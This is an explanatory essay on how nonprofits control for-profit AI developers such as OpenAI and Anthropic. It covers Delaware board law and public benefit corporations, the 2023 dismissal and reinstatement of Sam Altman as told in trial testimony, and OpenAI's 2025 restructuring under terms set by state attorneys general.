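# Nonprofit control of for-profit AI labs: boards, stakes and safety decisions

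## How a nonprofit can control a company

Under nonprofit control, an organisation with a public mission and no owners picks the people who run a business. Two of the largest developers of artificial intelligence have a version of this arrangement. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board of the for-profit company. At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects a majority of the board. Both arrangements are intended to let the company take investors' money without giving investors the final say over what it builds and when it releases it.

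Nonprofits controlled companies long before AI existed. Eldar and Orberg (2025), in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise*, list Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the businesses that European foundations control, and they sort these arrangements by what the nonprofit wants from the business. Some nonprofits want income to give away, and their companies compete for profit much like other companies. Others want the business itself to serve a social purpose, even when that costs money, and Eldar and Orberg put OpenAI in this group. A nonprofit can also want both, which gives it a reason to forbid some sales even though it benefits from the income.

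### Charities and the officials who supervise them

A charity is run for a purpose rather than for owners. California's courts accept any purpose that benefits the community, such as relieving poverty, according to the California *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity. A charity may pay its staff and run a surplus, but it may not distribute profits to anybody. The law also permanently commits its assets, including any stock in a company, to its purpose. The directors can dissolve the charity, but they must then pass its assets to another nonprofit with the same or a similar purpose.

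Directors of a charity, like directors of a company, have fiduciary duties, which require them to use their power on someone else's behalf. The duty of care requires the attention that an ordinarily prudent person would give in the same position, which includes asking questions before voting. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for their own gain. Unlike company directors, a charity's directors serve the organisation and its charitable beneficiaries, and any business the charity owns is a means to its charitable purpose. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, 2024) makes this point about OpenAI, describing it as a set of entities that exist to advance a charity's legal purposes.

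A charity has no stockholders to enforce its directors' duties, and its beneficiaries may be the public at large, who are too many and too loosely affected to organise. State attorneys general enforce those duties instead. In California, the Government Code's *Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act* (2024) gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. The California Attorney General justifies this role by saying that those assets benefit all Californians. The office can sue to recover what a charity has lost, and in cases of self-dealing it typically seeks to permanently remove the directors responsible.

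The charity itself can also sue, as can its directors, its officers, its members if it has any, and people with a contractual or property interest in its assets. Merely disliking how a charity behaves does not give a citizen the right to sue. Whether a donor can sue was an open question in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early donor, brought against OpenAI. OpenAI's charity is chartered in Delaware and based in San Francisco, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California both took part when it restructured, as The Philadelphia Inquirer described in *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*.

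A charity that needs a lot of capital cannot raise it by selling shares, because a share is a claim on profits, which a charity may not distribute. Running a heavily commercial business can also endanger its tax exemption. The usual solution is a for-profit subsidiary, which can sell shares to investors while the charity keeps control.

American tax law makes it harder for some charities than others to control a company. A private foundation, typically a charity with one donor or a few, faces a tax of up to 200 percent if it keeps more than 20 percent of a business, with narrow exceptions. Charities with broader support face few limits, and OpenAI's nonprofit qualified as one. Eldar and Orberg think the law has its priorities wrong because it guards closely against donors, who usually share the charity's mission, but does little about outside investors in the subsidiary, whose financial interests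 conflict with that mission.

### Who elects a company's board

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their boards. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs those who do. Stockholders act mostly by electing the board. *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* provides for an annual meeting to elect directors, and the sections that follow it give each share one vote and each seat to the candidate with the most votes. Holders of a majority of the votes can also remove directors, usually without giving a reason. Stockholders vote on some large matters, such as mergers, but not normally on product launches.

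Most of these rules are only defaults. The Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights* lets a company issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights, and with different rights to dividends and to whatever is left if the company dissolves. The certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document, sets the terms. It can give one class the right to elect directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause.

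One holder can have voting control of a company, which is the power to appoint and remove directors, while another has the economic stake, which is the right to a share of profits or sale value. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock both rely on this separation. The Delaware Code also defines a "controlling stockholder" by votes, so someone who can elect a majority of the board qualifies, however little their stock is worth.

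### What a public benefit corporation adds

In an ordinary Delaware company, the directors' ultimate aim is value for stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is also a for-profit company and can pay its stockholders dividends, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance three things: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The term can mislead readers of legal documents, because in California a "public benefit corporation" is a nonprofit charity and cannot pay dividends.

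The balancing duty is a good deal weaker than a charity's duty to its purpose, largely because of who can enforce it. Directors of a PBC owe no duty to the people the stated benefit would help, and the statute gives the attorney general no role in enforcing the balance. Only stockholders can sue over it, and only if they have enough "skin in the game" (Delaware Lawyer, 2022). In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2 percent of the shares, which would be about $10 billion of stock at a valuation of $500 billion, roughly OpenAI's in late 2025. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. The company must report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

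A stockholder who meets the threshold will still find it hard to win. Under the Delaware Code, directors satisfy their duty if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning stock in the company does not by itself make a director interested.

Delaware's Court of Chancery first applied these rules on July 29, 2026, in a case summarised in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026). A private PBC short of capital had borrowed from two existing investors on terms that would raise their holding from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent once the debt converted into stock. Other stockholders sued the directors who had negotiated the deal. When an ordinary company sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available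 for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that directors of a PBC must balance the three interests instead. He dismissed the claims, which mainly concerned whether the directors had tested the market properly and did not challenge the balancing as a whole.

That dispute was about a financing, but the reasoning should also apply to decisions about a product. A board that holds an informed discussion has good protection against angry investors, whether it then delays an AI model on safety grounds or releases it despite the concerns. The PBC form lets directors make a costly safety decision but does very little to compel one, so much depends on who the directors are and who can replace them.

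### One share against 27 percent

In a hypothetical PBC, two stockholders disagree about a product the chief executive wants to launch next month. Holder A thinks it is unsafe, and Holder B wants the revenue. A owns a single share that has no economic value but elects the whole board, while B owns 27 percent of the company's value and cannot elect any directors.

A cannot directly forbid the launch, because managing the business is the board's job. It can tell the directors what it thinks and, if they go ahead anyway, replace them with others who may stop the launch. It probably doesn't need to wait for the annual meeting, because A is the only voter and the Delaware Code lets stockholders elect directors by written consent unless the certificate rules that out.

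Replacing directors still gives A only indirect control, because the new directors make the decision, and it doesn't help if A learns of the launch only afterwards. The new directors owe duties to the company and all its stockholders, including B, so they cannot simply follow A's instructions. A controlling stockholder such as A can also be liable under the Delaware Code for disloyalty to the company or to the other stockholders. A is given the vote because it has no money at stake in the decision. Eldar and Orberg point out that a nonprofit can guard a mission without a claim on the profits.

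B cannot elect or remove directors, and it has no right to require the launch. It could sue the board over how it balanced interests, assuming B's share of the stock is close to its share of the value, but the legal standard makes such a suit unlikely to succeed. B's main leverage is that the company may need more money. B can refuse to invest again, or it can ask for contract terms that give it some of the influence its shares lack, such as a right to approve certain decisions. A's vote will probably decide the matter if the company can raise money elsewhere, but if it can't, the directors will listen to B regardless of who elected them.

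Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the company's 2025 restructuring, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the OpenAI Foundation kept the power to name directors. The foundation also owns about a quarter of the company, so it has a financial stake as well as that power.

Holder A might be a charity or, as at Anthropic, a purpose trust. The trustees of a purpose trust manage property to achieve a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people, so there is no beneficiary who could complain if they fail. Delaware law therefore provides for an "enforcer", appointed by the trust's terms or, failing that, by the Court of Chancery. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103* revised this arrangement in August 2025.

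### How commercial pressure gets in

B can influence the launch without using votes, and Eldar and Orberg consider this the main weakness of nonprofit control. They argue that when a company depends on an outside investor for capital, recruitment and other resources, the nonprofit's voting control may become "effectively meaningless". They don't think keeping investors' allies off the nonprofit's board is enough, since a formally independent board can still give way. They would add government supervision, because no certifier can easily measure whether a firm is developing AI responsibly. Their evidence that voting control can become meaningless comes mostly from one company, OpenAI, so it shows that control can fail this way but gives little indication of how often.

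Morley and colleagues report that Anthropic's founders see commerce differently and believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If the founders are right, some commercial pressure is part of the plan rather than a threat to it. A guardian who holds back a product would also give up some of the influence the mission depends on, so deciding to delay would be harder even for a guardian with no money at stake.

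The pressure can reach a safety decision through four channels:

- Investors can withhold the next round of funding, or attach conditions to it, if a delay threatens their return.
- Business partners that supply computing power or sell the product can press for a launch because their own revenue depends on it.
- Employees who hold equity lose money personally when the company's value falls, and they can take their skills to another employer.
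- Rival developers can release a similar product first, so that a delay loses customers without keeping the technology off the market.

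## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, chief executive of the company it controlled, and reinstated him within five days. They had the legal power to dismiss him, and no investor could vote them out. Three of the four directors who voted to fire him then left the board. Most of the detailed evidence about that week and the years before it comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in spring 2026. The witnesses were recalling events from years earlier, and several had money or a reputation at stake.

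### Why the charity created a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with no for-profit subsidiary. Its founders included Altman, Musk, the engineer Greg Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. In 2017 its software beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, and Altman testified that this persuaded the founders they needed far more money for computing power. They spent August and September discussing how to raise it. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported Altman's testimony that Musk accepted a for-profit subsidiary but wanted majority ownership and control of it. The talks ended without agreement. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million and left the board in February 2018.

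Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from other donors. Altman said this was far short of the hundreds of millions, and eventually billions, that the work required. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo disputed that OpenAI had needed investors, and noted that Stanford University had raised $3 billion. Altman replied that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a nonprofit through philanthropy. That figure was an estimate of the value of the charity's stake in the company by 2026, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI needed in 2018. Stanford is also a poor comparison, because it has generations of wealthy alumni and OpenAI was about three years old.

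A charity cannot sell a claim on its profits, so the remaining directors approved a subsidiary that could. OpenAI (2019), which had about 100 employees, announced the subsidiary that March. It said it would need billions of dollars for computing and for attracting staff, whom it could now pay partly in equity, as startups do. It also said it would focus on developing new AI technology rather than commercial products, and would work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI).

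### Control, caps and conflicts of interest

The new company, OpenAI LP, was a limited partnership. The nonprofit ran the business as general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners, with a financial interest but no control. Everyone who invested or took equity signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

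Each limited partner also accepted a cap on returns, which OpenAI negotiated in advance. The cap for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Anything the company earned beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. If the company succeeded, OpenAI expected this excess to be orders of magnitude larger than the investors' share.

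The cap was partly a way of sharing the benefits of AGI, but OpenAI also presented it as a safety measure. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that without a limit, the company would have an incentive to keep capturing value and might deploy something catastrophically dangerous. A cap makes an enormous gamble less attractive to investors, because the nonprofit would collect any returns above it. But it doesn't change the incentives for more ordinary decisions, such as whether to launch a product this month or next year. Until investors have made 100 times their money, another dollar of profit is worth as much to them as it would be in any other company. OpenAI replaced the caps with conventional equity in October 2025, according to its *Our structure*.

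Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, such as payouts. When OpenAI announced the structure, three of its eight directors were employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five were outsiders.

The rule covered stakes in OpenAI but not in other companies OpenAI might do business with. Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company, when OpenAI considered a large deal to buy energy from it. They disclosed their interests and did not vote on the deal. Local News Matters (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that the deal still gave her a bad feeling because Helion had not shown that its technology worked at scale. Zilis is a former adviser to Musk and the mother of four of his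 children, so she was not a neutral witness. But her complaint was as much about judgement as about disclosure, and a rule about who may vote does little to prevent poor judgement.

### Microsoft's money

Four months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). The journalist Karen Hao reconstructed the negotiations in her book *Empire of AI*, which draws on more than 300 interviews, and the magazine China Entrepreneur (中国企业家杂志) summarised her account in *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Several Microsoft executives had agreed to invest, but Bill Gates was unimpressed by an AI that played games and a robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube. He wanted a research assistant that could read books and answer questions about them. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model, partly to win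 him over.

After the deal, some members of the team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had obtained more access to OpenAI's technology than Altman had told them it would. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, including $10 billion in 2023 that also gave it greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property.

Microsoft did not get control of the nonprofit's board in return. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that Zilis once assured Musk by text message that Microsoft was not in control. She was right about the votes, but Microsoft supplied the computing power, had rights to some of the technology and had the money to employ everyone who worked on it. In November 2023, those advantages mattered more than votes on the board.

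### The promise to help a safer rival

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It explained that a race late in development might leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In 2019 the company added that it was willing to merge with such an organisation even if its investors received less or nothing.

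This was a striking commitment for a company with investors, and it had some legal support because the limited partners had signed agreements that put the Charter ahead of returns. But it was very hard to apply. The Charter gave outsiders no way to enforce it, and OpenAI would have had to judge for itself that a competitor shared its values, took safety seriously and was probably within two years of success. Each of those judgements is open to argument, and everyone at OpenAI with equity would have had a reason to argue against it.

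Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles in April 2026. Earlier that month, Altman wrote on his blog that the prospect of AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly so that nobody controlled it alone. Broad sharing might limit the power of whoever builds AGI first, but it does not replace the old promise because it does not slow anybody down.

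### What the directors knew about releases

A board can stop an unsafe product only if it learns of it in time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who had joined the board in 2021, testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She had said much the same in a 2024 podcast, which Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* covered. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* reports her testimony slightly differently, saying that an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about the launch. In both versions, management had not informed the directors. Zilis supported Toner on this point and said the entire board had expressed "extreme concern". Toner said she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not knowing things.

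OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT did not look like a major release at the time. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, replied in *The Economist* in May 2024 to criticism from Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director. They described ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. They also rejected the former directors' claims in general and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming". Business Insider covered the exchange in *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024).

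Their point about GPT-3.5 is fair with regard to danger. Adding a chat window to a model that customers already use is less risky than releasing a new model, and few people expected ChatGPT to become so popular. But the point doesn't answer Toner's complaint that Altman showed no interest in helping the board oversee him. Even if a board leaves routine launches to management, it needs to hear about them to decide which ones are routine.

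The disputes over GPT-4, a later and more capable model, bear more directly on safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told OpenAI's directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, but Toner later found that it had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Toner testified that she learned separately of a Microsoft release without approval, which may be the same episode.

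Another dispute concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, shortly before the dismissal. Toner testified that it was released without a review and that Altman had told the board it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the review. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

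It is less clear whether the model escaped review. According to AI Directory's short summary of her testimony, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's top lawyer, found that his account did not match Altman's, and made sure that the model went through the safety board anyway. If she meant GPT-4 Turbo, her testimony contradicts Toner's account. Sutskever had cited the GPT-4 Turbo episode against Altman in 2023, but in his 2025 deposition, published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he could not say whether the model had gone through review or whether Altman had opposed one. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but he had only heard about it from someone else.

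The best evidence is therefore about what Altman said to Murati, since she heard it herself and testified under oath. The evidence that OpenAI released an unreviewed model is much weaker, and none of these witnesses testified that the model harmed anyone. Musk's side paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, $1,500 an hour as an expert. He argued that if Altman had skipped the review and misled others about it, a nonprofit board could not accept this even if the model proved safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission (The Mendocino Voice (2026)). His opinion depends on facts that the witnesses disputed, but his account of the board's purpose seems right, since directors without technical staff of their own depend on others to follow the review process and report truthfully on it.

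Altman testified at the trial, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (*Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony*, 2026), and he regretted what he called misunderstandings. He attributed his dismissal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered, "I do not think so" (DW).

### How the board reached a majority

Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He testified that it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. That left Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the founder of the question-and-answer site Quora. Sutskever and the independent directors together had four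 of the six votes, so one defection would have produced a tie.

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people involved. He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

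Toner's own seat was in doubt that autumn. In October she had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI at the time, and Altman objected to the paper. Toner claims he then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board (Fortune (2024)). Sutskever also objected to the paper, which he considered close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and at one point he supported asking her to leave. The majority against Altman was therefore new and not very secure, which gave its members a reason to act quickly.

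The directors also had grievances unrelated to any model. They were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, although he said he did not benefit from it. OpenAI ended his ownership in April 2024. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another. Toner said she voted to dismiss him over his honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, and complaints from two senior managers about how he ran the company.

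A few weeks after the dismissal, Toner said it was about trust and not AI safety (Fortune (2023)). The two are hard to separate in an organisation like OpenAI, since a board that cannot believe its chief executive cannot make reliable safety decisions. But the directors were not halting a dangerous product, and popular accounts that say they were go beyond the evidence.

### Five days in November

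On Friday, November 17, Altman joined a video call from a hotel in Las Vegas, and Sutskever told him he was fired. The board said publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It also removed Brockman as chair and made Murati interim chief executive. The board had the authority to do all of this, and neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote.

Opposition grew quickly inside the company. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but that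 this was not one of them.

Toner's argument had some basis in charity law. The directors owed their duty to the charity's purpose, so they could let the company fail if it had become an obstacle to that purpose. An OpenAI lawyer nevertheless pressed her to reverse Altman's dismissal.

Over the weekend the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever did not know which side had first approached the other. He opposed the merger and remembered the other directors as much more favourable, especially Toner. The proposal was the closest anyone came that week to what OpenAI had said in 2019 about merging with a value-aligned organisation. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

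Microsoft meanwhile offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Employees wrote a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back. OpenAI had about 770 employees, and more than 750 signed the letter, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Murati, whose screenshots had supplied much of the case against Altman, was the first to sign, according to 中国企业家杂志. Sutskever signed too. By then the board had replaced Murati as interim CEO with Emmett Shear, an outsider.

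The employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty. A pending sale would have let them cash out some of their equity, and it was unlikely to go ahead on the same terms if the company collapsed. It is difficult to say how much this influenced them. Sutskever, who held equity himself, testified that he had not worried about losing it, but one director's account is weak evidence of what motivated the more than 750 people who signed the letter.

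Altman had asked Murati by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune (2026)). He testified that he was hurt and at first did not want to return. His main condition for returning was that the old board be replaced by a "stable" one that "would work with me". Molo suggested to him at the trial that the new directors had also needed approval from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive.

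On Tuesday, November 21, the board reinstated Altman, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Fortune (2023) reported that Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, became chair of the new board, joined by Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors to stay. Neither Altman nor Brockman was on this initial board. Nobody outside the old board had the legal power to replace it, so the directors themselves had to accept Altman's terms and agree to the departures and the new members.

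### The outside review

The new directors began by commissioning the law firm WilmerHale to conduct an outside review, which Taylor and Summers oversaw. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary but not the full report. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had been within its broad discretion to fire Altman but that his conduct had not required it. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, as Toner had. It also found that the old directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

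The two men who oversaw the review got their board seats through the settlement that restored Altman, which is a reason for caution. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but also that he had been too far removed from the inquiry to assess it. Zilis objected that the public never learned what had happened. Without the report, outsiders can't tell how WilmerHale weighed the claims about safety reviews. The firm's conclusion about the board's legal authority is more credible, however, because it favoured the directors who had lost.

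Some people inside OpenAI thought the new board was less equipped to oversee safety. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the company's preparations for AGI until late 2024, testified that its members lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. Altman now heads both the charity and the company. Molo asked him whether he would be able to fire himself if he stepped out of line, and Altman eventually said he had "no present intent of doing so". The exchange was partly for show, because the power to dismiss him belongs to the board, but the current directors know that most of those who dismissed him in 2023 lost their seats.

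### Could a better-prepared board have won?

Many of those involved blame the board's preparation. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. His memo named people the board might want to interview, but he did not speak to them. He said the idea had not occurred to him, and he recalled no discussion of it among the directors. He also wrongly expected that the staff would not "feel strongly either way".

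Murati's behaviour is the best evidence for this explanation. Many of the complaints about Altman were hers, yet she wanted him back, and testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been open about its reasons. The directors could not keep the support of their main source, so they had little chance of persuading several hundred employees who had heard none of the evidence.

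Before the dismissal, the directors had a reason for secrecy. Each additional interview would have made Altman more likely to find out, and Sutskever believed he would then have ended the discussions. This reason no longer applied on Friday afternoon, once Altman knew. That weekend, the directors could have described the safety approvals, the startup fund and the ChatGPT launch, but the public heard about much of this only in 2024, from Toner. The memo alleged retaliation against Murati, so the directors may have wanted to protect the executives who had confided in them. Even so, they asked hundreds of people to accept a decision that threatened their jobs and savings, and explained it in one vague sentence.

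A more pessimistic view, in line with Eldar and Orberg's argument about dependence on investors, is that no board could have held out, however well prepared, because the staff and the capital could both leave. Besides withholding further money, as any investor could, Microsoft could hire the staff. It already had rights to some of the technology and ran the computers, so it could have come close to rebuilding OpenAI outside the nonprofit's control. Zilis testified that Nadella described Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them", and that the remark changed her mind about who was in control.

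This also weakens Toner's argument that letting the company collapse might serve the mission. A collapse makes sense as a safety measure if the work stops, but if nearly everyone moves to Microsoft, the work continues and the charity loses its influence over it. Directors who cared only about the mission would have had good reason to give in, perhaps more than directors who cared about their seats. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus gives roughly this account of their decision in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*. He argues that the board restored Altman to keep the company alive, and he takes this as proof that its members acted in good faith.

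The evidence doesn't establish that any board would have lost. Signing a letter is easy, particularly when nearly all of one's colleagues have signed, and nobody found out how many of the 750 signatories would have gone to Microsoft. The threat was credible because almost all the staff joined it, and the board's own mistakes did much to unite them. If the directors had checked their evidence, published the main points on the first day and kept Murati's support, the staff might well have split. The board could then have kept part of the company running under a new chief executive, although the company would still have needed Microsoft's computers to train its next model.

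## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and the terms the states obtained

In September 2024, less than a year after Altman's return, news broke that he planned to end the nonprofit's control of OpenAI and take equity worth billions of dollars, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December, OpenAI published a plan to end that control, but it abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. On October 28, 2025, it completed a different restructuring, which left the nonprofit in control on terms the two states had negotiated, and Altman reportedly took no equity.

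### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

OpenAI (2024) proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a PBC that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the subsidiary for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The shares would have made the nonprofit one of the richest charities in history, but it would have had no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder.

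OpenAI restructured mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By the end of 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that under the old structure the board could not directly consider the interests of the people who financed the work. That limit was intentional, since every limited partner had agreed to put the mission before returns.

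The argument about money is stronger, but it treats capped returns and a charity's control as one issue. A cap plainly makes an investment less attractive, but it is much less obvious that investors mind a charity choosing the directors. OpenAI soon tested this by removing the caps while leaving the charity in control. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* quoted Altman as saying the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us". SoftBank reaffirmed a commitment of up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) then announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

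So investors did not need the charity to give up control. They may have accepted that control because they expected the charity to use it sparingly, and the funding figures are consistent with that explanation.

### Who opposed it

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy and an early critic, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company too much leeway to become a "normal company" (The Decoder, *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives*, 2024). On this view, generous grants to hospitals and schools would not connect the company's decisions about pricing and safety to the mission.

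In April 2025 Not For Private Gain, a campaign by former OpenAI employees and advocacy groups, appealed to both attorneys general in *An Open Letter*. The letter asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. It also warned the attorneys general that they would lose their power to protect the public. They supervise charities, so their authority over OpenAI's business depended on a charity controlling it.

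A separate group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, that month to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that the petition "advances serious misconceptions". OpenAI had already changed its plan when it sent this reply on May 15.

Musk was suing OpenAI and had tried to buy it. In February 2025, *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would answer its critics and help fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The idea behind Class N stock therefore came up partly as a takeover defence. Founders of ordinary companies often use stock with special voting rights to entrench themselves. Stock that keeps investors from taking control of a board also protects its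 current members, so how much it helps the mission depends on who those members are.

### The reversal and the deal with the states

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Bret Taylor, the chair, said the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Bonta and Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general. Jennings had opened a review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, Moelis. The two accounts are compatible, but the states were probably the main reason for the change, since they could have gone to court to block the deal.

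Taylor called the new structure "extremely close" to the old one, but critics disagreed. In its reply to the May announcement, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the existing subsidiary's operating agreement put the charitable mission above everything else, whereas directors of a PBC only have to balance it against other interests. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and Its Charitable Purpose* argued that the mission would play a much weaker role, even if the nonprofit chose every director. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the states to reject the revised plan too, arguing that OpenAI had in effect functioned as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023.

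California and Delaware each agreed not to object to the restructuring, though neither formally approved it. In return, OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, most of which appear in both the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and Delaware's Statement of No Objection.

### Choosing directors and dismissing them

The OpenAI Foundation holds the Class N stock of OpenAI Group, which gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Investors cannot elect directors, no matter how many ordinary shares they buy.

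The Foundation's power to remove directors is not exclusive. Transformer's summary says the Foundation has the sole power to appoint and remove directors, but in the agreement with the California Attorney General the word "sole" applies only to appointments. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) found that the company's certificate of incorporation lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Stockholders other than the Foundation may remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months.

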